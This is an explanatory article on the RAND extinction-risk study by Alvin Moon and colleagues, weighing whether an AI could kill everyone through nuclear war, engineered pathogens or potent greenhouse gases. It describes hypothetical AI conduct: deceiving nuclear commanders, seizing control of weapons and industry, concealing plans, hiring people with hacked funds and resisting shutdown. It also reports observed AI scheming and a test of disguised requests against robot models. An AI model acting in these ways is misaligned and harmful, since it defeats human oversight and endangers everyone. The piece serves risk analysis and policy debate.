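# Alvin Moon and RAND's analyses of human extinction and biological attack from AI

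## Who is Alvin Moon, and what did the RAND extinction study set out to test?

Alvin Moon is a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a US non-profit that researches public policy and national security. In May 2025 he and two RAND colleagues, Michael Vermeer and Emily Lathrop, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to work out, step by step, whether an AI system could kill every human with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet.

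Such warnings were familiar by then. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* places it two months after an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction, and Moon and his co-authors tried to supply that explanation.

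### Moon's work

Moon trained in mathematical physics before working on extinction risk. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Davis, in 2020 under Bruno Nachtergaele. His dissertation, listed by the Mathematics Genealogy Project, was on quantum spin chains, which are rows of particles that each interact with their neighbours. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen. His RAND staff page lists his current fields as AI and emerging technologies, cybersecurity, supply chains and workforce development.

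In their supply-chain paper *Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs*, Geneson, Moon and three colleagues (2023), all at RAND, studied how much missing supplier data can distort a ranking of an economy's most important firms. Most countries do not require companies to disclose all their suppliers. The researchers scored each firm by its role as a direct and indirect supplier, using a measure mathematically equivalent to the PageRank score that Google used to rank websites. They proved that if each firm's records lack at most a share δ of its inputs, and labour's share of production is α, then the errors across all firms add up to at most δ(1 − α)(2 − δ) / (α(1 − δ)). With a tenth of the inputs missing and labour's share at one half, that limit is about 0.21, against scores that sum to 1. If whole firms are missing from the data, this bound no longer holds,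 and the worst-case error does not shrink to zero however small the missing share.

Moon has since returned to AI risk. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), which he co-wrote with Geist, Meyer and others, borrows warning indicators from ecology.

### Who did the study

Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, proposed the project. He describes the team as a scientist (himself), an engineer and a mathematician. Moon is the mathematician, which leaves Lathrop as the engineer. Vermeer does not say who did which part of the report, and Moon's job title alone does not show that he did the calculations.

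The fullest account of the design comes from Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article that Scientific American ran on 6 May 2025 under the label "Opinion". Where he describes the method, he is reporting what the team did. Where he argues for a policy he often writes "we", but the article carries his name alone, and nobody should assume that Moon holds the same opinions. (Vermeer also misdates the Statement on AI Risk to 2024.)

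### The hypothesis

The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", as Vermeer put it in Scientific American. The hypothesis was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe out with any tools it might acquire.

A single counterexample would disprove the hypothesis, so the team needed only one chain of events in which every step was feasible and no one survived. RAND calls this method scenario-based analysis. It involves working through specific chains of events to see what each step requires, without assigning a probability to the whole. The technology site The Sociable called the exercise a wargame, but it had no players or moves. If the team had found no such chain, the hypothesis would have survived, but with weak support, because three people had examined only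 three areas.

The word "conclusively" makes the test harder to interpret, because a scenario that can be neither shown to work nor shown to fail leaves the hypothesis standing without showing that humanity is safe. Much of the work ended close to this kind of uncertainty, judging from the passages of the report that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team found no plausible way to extinction through nuclear weapons, could not rule out pathogens, and called the heating scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" while admitting that AI's part in it was unclear. The word "potential" matters because gases that could make the Earth uninhabitable threaten humanity whoever releases them, but they refute a hypothesis about AI only if an AI could carry out the plan.

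### Why only extinction counts

The team defined an extinction threat as something that could kill every human. It excluded global catastrophes and the collapse of civilisation, so long as survivors could rebuild.

This is a very high bar. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The smallest group that could do so is called the minimum viable population. To reduce 8 billion people to 3,000, an event would have to kill about 99.99996 percent of them. Most of the difficulty would be in killing the last hundredth of a percent, because those people would tend to be remote, immune or well hidden.

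Extinction can become inevitable while some people are still alive, because it also depends on whether the survivors can sustain a population. About 800,000 people living in bands of fifty across six continents would not function as one population. They would have to find each other, feed themselves and raise children. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, says a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans, in every environment they inhabit, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

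In a passage that The Sociable reprinted, Moon and his colleagues also warn that a shrunken population would be far more exposed to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable group survived. This concession is important because the study depends on a distinction between catastrophe and extinction, and they acknowledge that a catastrophe may eventually lead to extinction.

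Vermeer says the team defined extinction strictly because it wanted to take the risk of extinction seriously. Many people use the term more loosely, so two experts can agree on every fact and still disagree about "extinction risk". Insiders trade guesses at "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about some existential disaster, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. It would include an event that killed 99.99 percent of humanity, but RAND's team would not count that as extinction.

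### Capability without odds

The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. This let them avoid a long argument about the goals of future systems, which a study of nuclear weapons and pathogens could not settle.

Intent still mattered to the analysis. The authors judged that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless some actor deliberately sought it, and that even such an actor would face significant constraints. They therefore included an aim to cause extinction among the four things they thought an AI would need. They left open how likely an AI is to acquire such an aim, by design or by accident.

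They also declined to give odds. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and the team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy or reduce risk. Their doubt is understandable, since a government could read that range as permission to ignore the matter or as a reason to drop everything else. *Extinction of the human species* also observes that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so there is no track record to check a forecast against. In September 2026 Axios still reported that there was no scientific way to determine the odds.

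RAND had been more willing to estimate likelihoods a year earlier. Its general assessment of global catastrophic risk (RAND, 2024) covered six hazards (AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes) and estimated their likelihood where its researchers thought this feasible.

In his article, Vermeer argues against halting AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about the benefits and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He may be right, but weighing benefits against a risk requires at least a rough idea of how big the risk is. The scenarios do not provide one, so his argument against a halt rests on his own judgement.

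His other recommendations are better supported, since each would disrupt a step in one of the chains of events that could lead to extinction. Fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would all improve humanity's chances, however likely extinction is and whether the attacker is an AI or a group of people.

### Must an AI keep to three routes?

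The team chose three routes that people commonly regard as existential threats: nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change. RAND's 2024 list consists of these three plus AI itself, impacts and supervolcanoes, though Vermeer does not give that as the reason for the choice. All three also involve quantities that researchers can work with, such as numbers of warheads or tonnes of gas. Vermeer's article mentions nanotechnology, which some people expect a superintelligence to use, but does not analyze it.

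The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, objected to this within weeks. It argued that the team had given no reason why an AI much cleverer than they are would use only methods they had thought of.

A positive finding would stand even though the study tested only three routes, one at a time, because a route that works does so regardless of what other routes exist. The negative findings are less conclusive. Even proof that all three routes fail would show only that AI is not an extinction threat by any one of those means alone. The researchers partly conceded this. The Sociable quotes them as saying that a capable adversary might realistically combine methods. In their example, an engineered pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived.

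The team had good reason to begin with the known routes to extinction. Nobody can analyse a method that nobody has imagined, and any AI would have to act through physical means, constrained by energy, distance and the number of people. But this doesn't support a general conclusion. When Vermeer writes that it will be "very hard" for AI to get rid of everyone, his claim is best read as applying to the routes his team examined.

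### Losing control before losing lives

The Observatory's other, more serious objection concerns the order of events. People who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone they intend to rule. The Observatory cites the Dutch surrender of May 1940, when a country of 9 million gave up after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. An AI might likewise take power while killing few people. If it wanted extinction, it could bring that about later, by any method and at any pace. The event to worry about would then be loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, and this could happen while nearly everyone is still alive.

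The historical comparison is rather loose. The bombing of Rotterdam came after several days of fighting against a much stronger army, and the Dutch who surrendered expected to go on living under occupation. Other countries fought on, and Allied armies eventually drove the occupiers out. If an AI took over the whole world, there would be no one outside to drive it out, but its task would also be far larger than the German army's in the Netherlands.

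The argument still holds, even though its example is weak. Much of the difficulty in the RAND scenarios comes from resistance. The attacker has to evade international monitoring while making enormous quantities of gas, or reach communities that have isolated themselves because they can see what is coming. An AI already in charge would have no inspectors to evade and no deadline to meet. Physical limits are harder to overcome. Control over governments does not by itself add to the roughly 12,000 warheads that exist or make a nuclear winter colder. But an AI with decades to act could build more warheads, so even this limit is partly a limit on what an attacker could do quickly.

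Moon and his co-authors deliberately chose a narrow question, and that is the best answer to the Observatory. They examined only techniques that might kill everyone and offered no reassurance about lesser catastrophes. Other RAND researchers have treated loss of control as a danger in its own right. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Vermeer took up the subject himself that November in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which counts any case in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. It cites the extinction report on the capabilities a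 truly threatening system would have. Neither definition requires that anyone die. Lawmakers have started to use the concept too. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The narrow question is legitimate, and a careful answer is useful to anyone deciding which weapons and chemicals to guard most closely. But that answer can't settle the wider debate. If an AI started a nuclear war and a million people survived, the RAND team would correctly record that humanity had not gone extinct, even if the AI then governed the survivors.

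## Could AI kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases?

### Nuclear weapons

The RAND team considered three ways in which AI might cause a nuclear war, according to the passages that The Sociable reprinted. A government might deliberately include AI models in the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. An AI might deceive the people in command, either with messages about an adversary that persuade them to strike or with falsified technical data and signals. If safeguards had weakened, an AI might also take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through computer networks.

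The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) reports that the RAND team considered at least two of these, deception and unauthorised control, serious risks. The team's only reason for not calling them existential, it says, was that a single nuclear winter seemed unlikely to kill everyone. The verdict therefore depends on how much damage the weapons can do, rather than on keeping AI from causing a launch.

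Writing in Scientific American, Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries hold. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Weapons aimed at the areas with the most to burn would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

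Moon had worked on this question a year earlier. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), RAND's assessment of six global hazards, lists him and Edward Geist as the team for nuclear war, and their chapter has the numbers that Vermeer's article lacks. They start with nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere to block sunlight for years. Suppose an attacker dropped fifty 15-kiloton weapons on each of the 31 cities that had at least 10 million inhabitants in 2016. On the worst assumptions, each city would emit up to 5.22 million tonnes of soot and nearly all of it would reach the stratosphere. The total would be under 165 million tonnes, compared with 750 to 2,500 million for the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. If only 6 percent of the soot rose that high, as a more conservative estimate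 assumes, the total would be below 10 million.

That attack uses 1,550 weapons, about an eighth of today's stockpile, but extra warheads would add little soot once the big cities had burned, because the limit is how much fuel the cities contain. At the same worst-case rate, reaching 750 million tonnes would take about 144 cities that burned like the very largest. A footnote in the chapter acknowledges that strikes on every city of more than a million people could produce enough soot to cause extinction, but only if all of those cities met the worst-case assumptions, which it calls implausible.

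The dinosaur comparison is also imprecise, because it gives the amount of soot that accompanied one mass extinction, and nobody knows the smallest amount that would kill everyone. Still, Alan Robock, whom the chapter describes as a leading nuclear winter researcher, expects such a war to end civilisation but thinks "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way".

Newer work has not overturned that judgement, though it makes any single soot figure harder to trust. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, found large uncertainties at almost every step: what would burn in a modern city, how much black carbon the fires would emit, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would wash out. The height matters because smoke in the lower atmosphere clears in days or weeks, while smoke in the stratosphere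 can stay for years. The report includes no new modelling and leaves out radioactive fallout, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that people would survive. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, in line with current military doctrine, which an AI that wanted everyone dead would have no reason to follow.

In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a ground-level explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Willis and colleagues calculate from this that covering all the Earth's land would take 60,000 such weapons, and even then people in good shelters could survive. If each of today's 12,000 warheads were that powerful, which most are not, their fallout would cover about a fifth of the land.

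But Moon and Geist accept that nuclear weapons could cause extinction if somebody designed and used them for that purpose. The strategist Herman Kahn called such a weapon a "doomsday machine" and thought it physically possible, and Moon and Geist agree that it might be. They note that the American and Soviet weapons complexes could have built 60,000 one-megaton bombs. An AI set on extinction would have the necessary intent, but it would need an arsenal that does not exist. The conclusion about nuclear weapons therefore applies only to the arsenals of today and the near future, and it would need revising if stockpiles grew many times over.

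In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez says she thinks extinction would be very unlikely even after a nuclear catastrophe that killed 90 percent of people, wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate. The 800 million survivors would have leftover food stocks, some could fish, and farming might continue in less affected regions, perhaps in the Southern Hemisphere. They would have to manage without normal agriculture for a decade at most. In a survey that Willis and colleagues cite, specialists gave an 8 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 but only a 0.55 percent chance of extinction from one.

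### Pathogens

Pathogens are harder to dismiss than nuclear weapons, mainly because an infection multiplies in each person who catches it, while a stock of warheads runs out. The team did not rule out extinction by pathogen, and Vermeer is a little firmer in Scientific American, where he says they deemed pandemics "a plausible extinction threat". He thinks pathogens could probably be designed to be, in combination, nearly 100 percent lethal, and that AI could help them spread quickly around the world.

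A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave 800,000 people alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 percent, cutting the number of survivors by a further factor of 160.

Those percentages refer to the whole population, and a disease kills only people who catch it. If a share *a* of a population *N* becomes infected, and a share *f* of the infected die, the number of survivors is *N*(1 − *af*). Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, the people who were not infected would survive.

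| Share of people infected | Share of the infected who die | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 400 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | about 1.6 million |
| 99.99994% | 100% | about 5,000 |

The first row is close to the upper end of what has occurred naturally. Willis and colleagues quote a source saying that the most widespread infections reportedly reach a little over 95 percent of a given population. The source adds that no known disease combines the worst levels of spread, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, although each exists separately.

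Isolated communities are the main obstacle to killing everyone with a pathogen. Some people live far from everyone else, and many more would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. A deadlier disease would probably give them more reason to do so. Vermeer calls this the key limitation, because the AI would have to infect these communities or kill them in some other way. The first wave of a pandemic would therefore not be enough, and the AI would have to keep acting while power stations and supply chains were failing.

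Biology also makes the outcome hard to plan. A disease that makes people very ill very quickly tends to keep them from mixing with others, which slows its spread. Pathogens also change as they pass from person to person, and can become more or less dangerous. Three recent coronavirus outbreaks came from viruses with very similar genomes yet differed greatly in scale and severity, according to RAND's 2024 pandemic chapter, on which Moon is not listed. If specialists can't reliably predict such differences, a designer could hardly count on killing the last ten-thousandth of the population. A much more capable AI might understand the biology far better, though, which is one reason the team left the question open.

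Humanity has survived severe pandemics, but that offers limited reassurance about an AI attack, because nobody designed those diseases or searched for the survivors to kill them. The chapter cites estimates that the plague of Justinian, which began in 541, killed between 33 and 40 percent of people worldwide, and that the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million.

Rodriguez's work helps show how much that second difference matters. She argues that scattered survivors are hard to wipe out because their misfortunes are mostly unrelated. A drought that kills one group doesn't affect a group on another continent. If 800,000 survivors lived in 800 communities of 1,000 people, and each community independently had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez gets the same figure for 800 larger groups.

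Suppose an AI is deliberately pursuing these communities. If it increases each one's chance of destruction to 99.9 percent, the chance of extinction rises to 45 percent, and at 99.99 percent it is 92 percent. The assumption of independence would also begin to fail, because an attacker that had learned how to find one hidden community could use the same knowledge to find the next. Scattering therefore protects people less well against an enemy than against bad luck. These probabilities are invented, and the verdict on pathogens depends largely on how well an AI could search the world after a collapse, which nobody knows.

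Published estimates show how little anyone can say about the odds. Willis and colleagues cite Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used historical data to put the risk of extinction from biological warfare at 0.00005 percent a year. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, but over a hundred years Ord's is more than 600 times higher. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that historical data miss the main source of future danger, new technology.

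Early warning would help on almost any of these estimates, because it gives communities time to isolate themselves before the infection arrives. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which RAND researchers have since rehearsed how governments might respond to a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Moon and his co-authors doubt that such an accident could cause extinction, because nobody would carry out the follow-up attacks.

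### Greenhouse gases

Ordinary climate change would fall well short of causing extinction, even if AI sped it up. Vermeer expects people would move to wherever they could still live, as far as the poles if necessary. The 2024 assessment put the probability of more than 4°C of warming at under 1 percent. Most of the economic studies it reviewed found that 5°C of warming would cut household incomes by less than a tenth, although some newer ones project losses of more than half of global output by 2100. Even with losses that large, humanity would survive, though the world would be much poorer and a great many people would die.

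The dangerous use of greenhouse gases is malicious geoengineering, the deliberate release of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Industry can make these gases in quantity, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that "a few hundred megatons" (a megaton here is a million tonnes of gas) would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. He points out that this is less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year.

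A tonne of a gas with a global warming potential of 10,000 traps 10,000 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a set period. As a rough illustration, releasing 300 megatons of such a gas would be equivalent to releasing 3,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 75 years of emissions at the current rate of around 40 gigatonnes a year.

It is also only somewhat more than all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since 1850, and the planet has so far warmed by roughly 1.5°C. By this comparison, the release would be a disaster but would not obviously make the Earth uninhabitable. The comparison is crude, because global warming potential usually covers only the heat a gas traps over 100 years, and a long-lived gas keeps trapping heat after that. The measure also describes the effect of adding a little gas to today's atmosphere, and the effect of adding a huge amount may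 not be proportional. It doesn't give a temperature either, which would depend on how clouds, ice and oceans responded. A more potent gas or a larger release would cause more warming. Vermeer's article includes no calculation, so readers can see that industry could produce the quantity but can't check that it would make the Earth uninhabitable.

Remote villages and well-stocked islands offer some protection from war and disease, but none from a climate in which nobody can live anywhere. If greenhouse gases could heat the planet that much, the attacker wouldn't have to hunt down the last few thousand people. This is why the RAND researchers called this route, and not the pathogen one, a potential falsification of their hypothesis.

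They were much less sure what AI would contribute. According to The Sociable, they thought an AI would need to aim for extinction, organise large-scale chemical manufacturing, and hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. A government or a very large company could in principle do the manufacturing without any AI. Hiding the effects looks hardest, because these gases mix throughout the atmosphere, where scientists in many countries can measure them. The plastics comparison understates the difficulty, because the plastics industry took decades to reach its present size and has never had to keep its factories secret.

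People would also have time to respond, since the oceans warm slowly. They could shut the factories down, and might try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Willis and colleagues list such methods as options for limiting climate change, but describe them as experimental. People would also have to keep cooling the planet for centuries, because the gases last that long.

### Combined attacks and the survivors

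In RAND's example of a combined attack, nuclear strikes follow a pathogen. If the pathogen killed 99 percent of humanity, 80 million people would remain, or nearly 7,000 for each of the world's 12,000 warheads. The strikes could kill a large share of the survivors if they had gathered in towns. If they were living in bands of fifty, there would be 1.6 million bands, far more than the warheads could hit.

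Some combinations of disasters would harm survivors in ways that neither disaster could alone. A nuclear winter might force an isolated community to go looking for food, exposing its members to the disease they had been hiding from. A world that depended on artificial cooling would heat up rapidly if a war or a pandemic stopped the work. But one attack can also hinder another. Nuclear war would halt much of the travel that spreads disease, and it could cut off the electricity that the AI needed. Combining methods creates more possible routes to extinction, but the combined risk is not simply the sum of the separate risks.

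The authors also worried that a small surviving population might not last. Rodriguez is fairly optimistic about 800,000 survivors, even with badly damaged infrastructure and a temporary change in climate. She expects leftover supplies to last one to ten years, giving people time to learn to farm and fish. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, well above the 100 to 1,000 people she gives as the minimum viable population. This suggests that an attacker might not need to cut the population to Vermeer's few thousand directly, because hunger, bad weather and disease could reduce it further.

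Her estimates leave out a second catastrophe, which Moon and his co-authors warn about. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some cataclysms of the distant past might have wiped humans out had they happened today. Such events are rare. The 2024 assessment expects a volcanic supereruption about once in 15,000 years and a large asteroid or comet about once in 10 million. A population of 5,000 survivors growing by 1 percent a year would need about 1,000 years to reach 100 million, and the chance of a supereruption in that time is between 6 and 7 percent. That risk is worth worrying about, but it is too small to make extinction likely. A high risk would have to come mainly from far more frequent events, namely droughts, epidemics and failed harvests, and would be greatest if all the survivors lived in one region.

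## What would an AI need in order to succeed, and what would give warning?

Moon and his co-authors listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any of their three routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people without being caught, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer says in Scientific American that the plan would fail if the AI lacked any of them. If he is right, people could prevent extinction by denying an AI just one of the four. Even an AI with all four could fail, for example because the world has too few warheads.

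### Four capabilities

The team included the objective because a disaster that nobody directs tends to leave survivors. The Sociable reports that the team gave a different reason for greenhouse gases, which was that nobody could make that much gas unintentionally because the work would have to be hidden from human observers.

That reason is weaker because it assumes people could still shut the factories if they found out. AI systems that had already escaped human control would not need to hide them. They might release the gases as a by-product of some industrial project, out of indifference to the harm rather than an intent to kill. A person could also give an AI the objective of causing extinction. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* praises the team for concentrating on capabilities, largely because the objective can come from different sources. It argues that once an AI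 is able to take control, the danger exists whether the AI has the wrong goals or a malicious person is directing it.

An AI would need to control physical systems, because text and code do not kill anyone by themselves. The report refers to cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery run by software, such as a chemical plant or a power grid. An AI would need the means to launch nuclear weapons in one scenario and the infrastructure for chemical manufacturing in another. A launch could take minutes, but making a few hundred million tonnes of gas would mean running an entire industry, probably for years.

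An AI would need persuasion and deception, because otherwise people would notice the plan and stop it. Secrecy is especially hard when a plan needs many helpers. As an invented example, suppose a chemical programme employed 1,000 people, and each had a 1 in 200 chance of realising what it was for and telling someone. The chance that all of them would stay silent is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1 percent. An AI could improve its odds by giving each worker a small, innocent-looking task, but it would still have to explain the finished product.

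To succeed, an AI would need to keep running without human maintainers after the first attack. Computers depend on electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently provide. The Sociable describes a scenario in which an AI uses drones to spread a virus. The authors argue that the infrastructure keeping the AI running would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Some isolated communities would probably still be alive then, and the AI could no longer reach them.

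The last requirement, surviving without maintainers, fits the greenhouse-gas route less well. It is on the general list for all three scenarios, but The Sociable gives only three minimum capabilities for this route: large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective. The gases would go on trapping heat for centuries after the AI had stopped working. The AI might still need to survive for decades to prevent people from cooling the planet, but if they couldn't cool it anyway, the three capabilities would be enough.

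### Hired hands or robots?

The Existential Risk Observatory complains that RAND's researchers thought an AI would need generally capable robots to be widespread, when it could hire people or persuade them to help. The AI could pay them by hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. It might also influence whole populations through traditional and social media, so that few people resisted.

The objection is right about the early stages of an attack, but the report seems to allow for this. In the passage that The Sociable summarises, an AI needs "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics". People already build factories and run laboratories for employers whose wider aims they don't know.

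Human helpers would become less useful to an AI over time, because a pandemic meant to kill everyone would also kill the ordinary workers it relied on. The AI could try to protect a small crew, perhaps by persuading them that they were saving civilisation. Five hundred people in a well-stocked shelter might keep a data centre and a power station running while the AI pursued everyone else. If it then abandoned them, they might be too few for humanity to recover.

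So general-purpose robots are not strictly necessary. But 500 people could not mine fuel, refine it and manufacture replacement chips, so the AI would depend on stockpiles and have to finish before those stockpiles ran out. Robots able to run a whole industrial economy would remove that deadline. The fourth requirement makes more sense as a need to outlast the collapse of society, whether with robots, a protected crew or large stores of parts.

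A commenter on the Observatory's article thinks drones are probably already good enough to help spread a disease. Even if they are, flying a drone is much easier than repairing the electricity grid that charges it.

### Robots and deception in late 2026

Robots have improved quickly since the RAND team wrote its report. On 10 November 2026, Parada announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning images and instructions into robot movements (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the overall job while another moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

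This shows that a robot can do a useful factory job without someone steering it, but not that robots can run a factory. The task was narrow, and DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted. A 96 percent success rate may also be too low when nobody is there to fix mistakes. If a repair took 50 steps and each worked 96 percent of the time, the whole repair would succeed about 13 percent of the time. A robot that could notice its errors and try again would do much better, so the ability to recover may matter more than the success rate on a single step.

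General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The new scenes matter because an AI working without people would repeatedly face conditions it had not practised in. But in the simulation, dropped objects do no damage and the power stays on.

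How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a library of ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers. Their humanoid tidied a kitchen it had never seen and fetched medicine that was out of view when it started. An AI trying to survive without people would need a far larger library, covering high-voltage equipment, pumps, mines and chip factories, and somebody would have to build the robots first. RAND has since examined the convergence of robotics and frontier AI as a national security risk.

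More robots would also give an attacker more machines to hijack. DeepMind released a test of whether disguised requests can trick a robot's model into breaking its safety rules, and 凤凰网 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them. An earlier robotics model resisted 82 percent. An attacker who can try thousands of times may still need only a few successes.

The evidence on deception is harder to interpret. Vermeer wrote in 2025 that developers had already observed AI that could scheme and deceive. In September 2026, Axios reported recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. It also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which said that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios wrote that these systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching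 real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

These findings are compatible, because a model can deceive someone during one task without being able to hide an industrial programme from every government for years. Deceptive behaviour also does not show that a system aims to cause extinction, since it might deceive people simply to finish the job it was given. But the cases make it unsafe to assume that AI systems will be honest about what they are doing, and much of the monitoring of AI would be easier if they were.

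### Would there be time to respond?

The four capabilities are also the obvious things to watch for. For instance, governments can track whether robots are beginning to maintain power stations without people, or whether AI systems are gaining access to weapons and chemical plants. The team thought an extinction threat would develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

That is most convincing for greenhouse gases, which would take years to make and longer to heat the oceans. It is less convincing for a pandemic, which could spread around the world in weeks, although the search for isolated survivors would take much longer. A nuclear exchange could be over in hours, so any useful warning would have to come before the launch, while an AI was gaining access to the weapons or the trust of the people who control them.

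Slowness helps only if people recognise the threat while they can still act. An AI that was good at deception would hide the signs people were looking for, so they might get the least warning in the most dangerous cases. Physical evidence is more dependable. An AI could falsify a factory's records, but falsifying atmospheric measurements made independently in dozens of countries would be much harder.

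The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives another reason to doubt that slow threats are safe. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes her idea of "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a critical event causes an irreversible collapse. People might have decades to respond and still fail, because no single harm seems serious enough to justify drastic action. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a sudden catastrophe, but she says the hypothesis needs more support.

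Researchers elsewhere look for warning signs in the behaviour of AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* applies a method intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats. It identifies seven patterns of behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control if they appeared consistently, and reports that some have already appeared in experiments or in real use. Such signs could appear earlier than robots in power stations, but they are more ambiguous, because a model may misbehave in a test without the means to cause a disaster.

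Most of Vermeer's recommendations address hazards such as nuclear arsenals rather than AI itself. He also supports AI safety research, even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it would also reduce lesser but more certain harms. The Observatory calls the team's approach "wait and see" and considers it irresponsible. That label is a little unfair, since cutting nuclear arsenals is a precaution taken in advance. But the measures on weapons, gases and disease would not prevent an AI from acquiring any of the four capabilities. The team's own list suggests more direct steps, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch systems and ensuring that essential infrastructure can't run for long without people.

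### The argument over halting AI

Vermeer opposes halting AI as a precaution because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. The strongest reply is that a halt would only delay the benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently, along with everything else. Suppose AI would add a fifth to the value of each year of human life, and a halt lasted ten years. People would lose the equivalent of two ordinary years. If humanity could otherwise expect another 1,000 years, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years would want a reduction of more than 2/50, or 4 percentage points.

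Forecasters with different estimates of the risk could disagree about a halt even if they agreed on its downsides. The case for a halt also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which might be almost nothing if some countries ignored it or researchers learned little about safety in the meantime. Vermeer's appeal to uncertainty doesn't settle the matter, because a risk that nobody can measure may be larger or smaller than expected.

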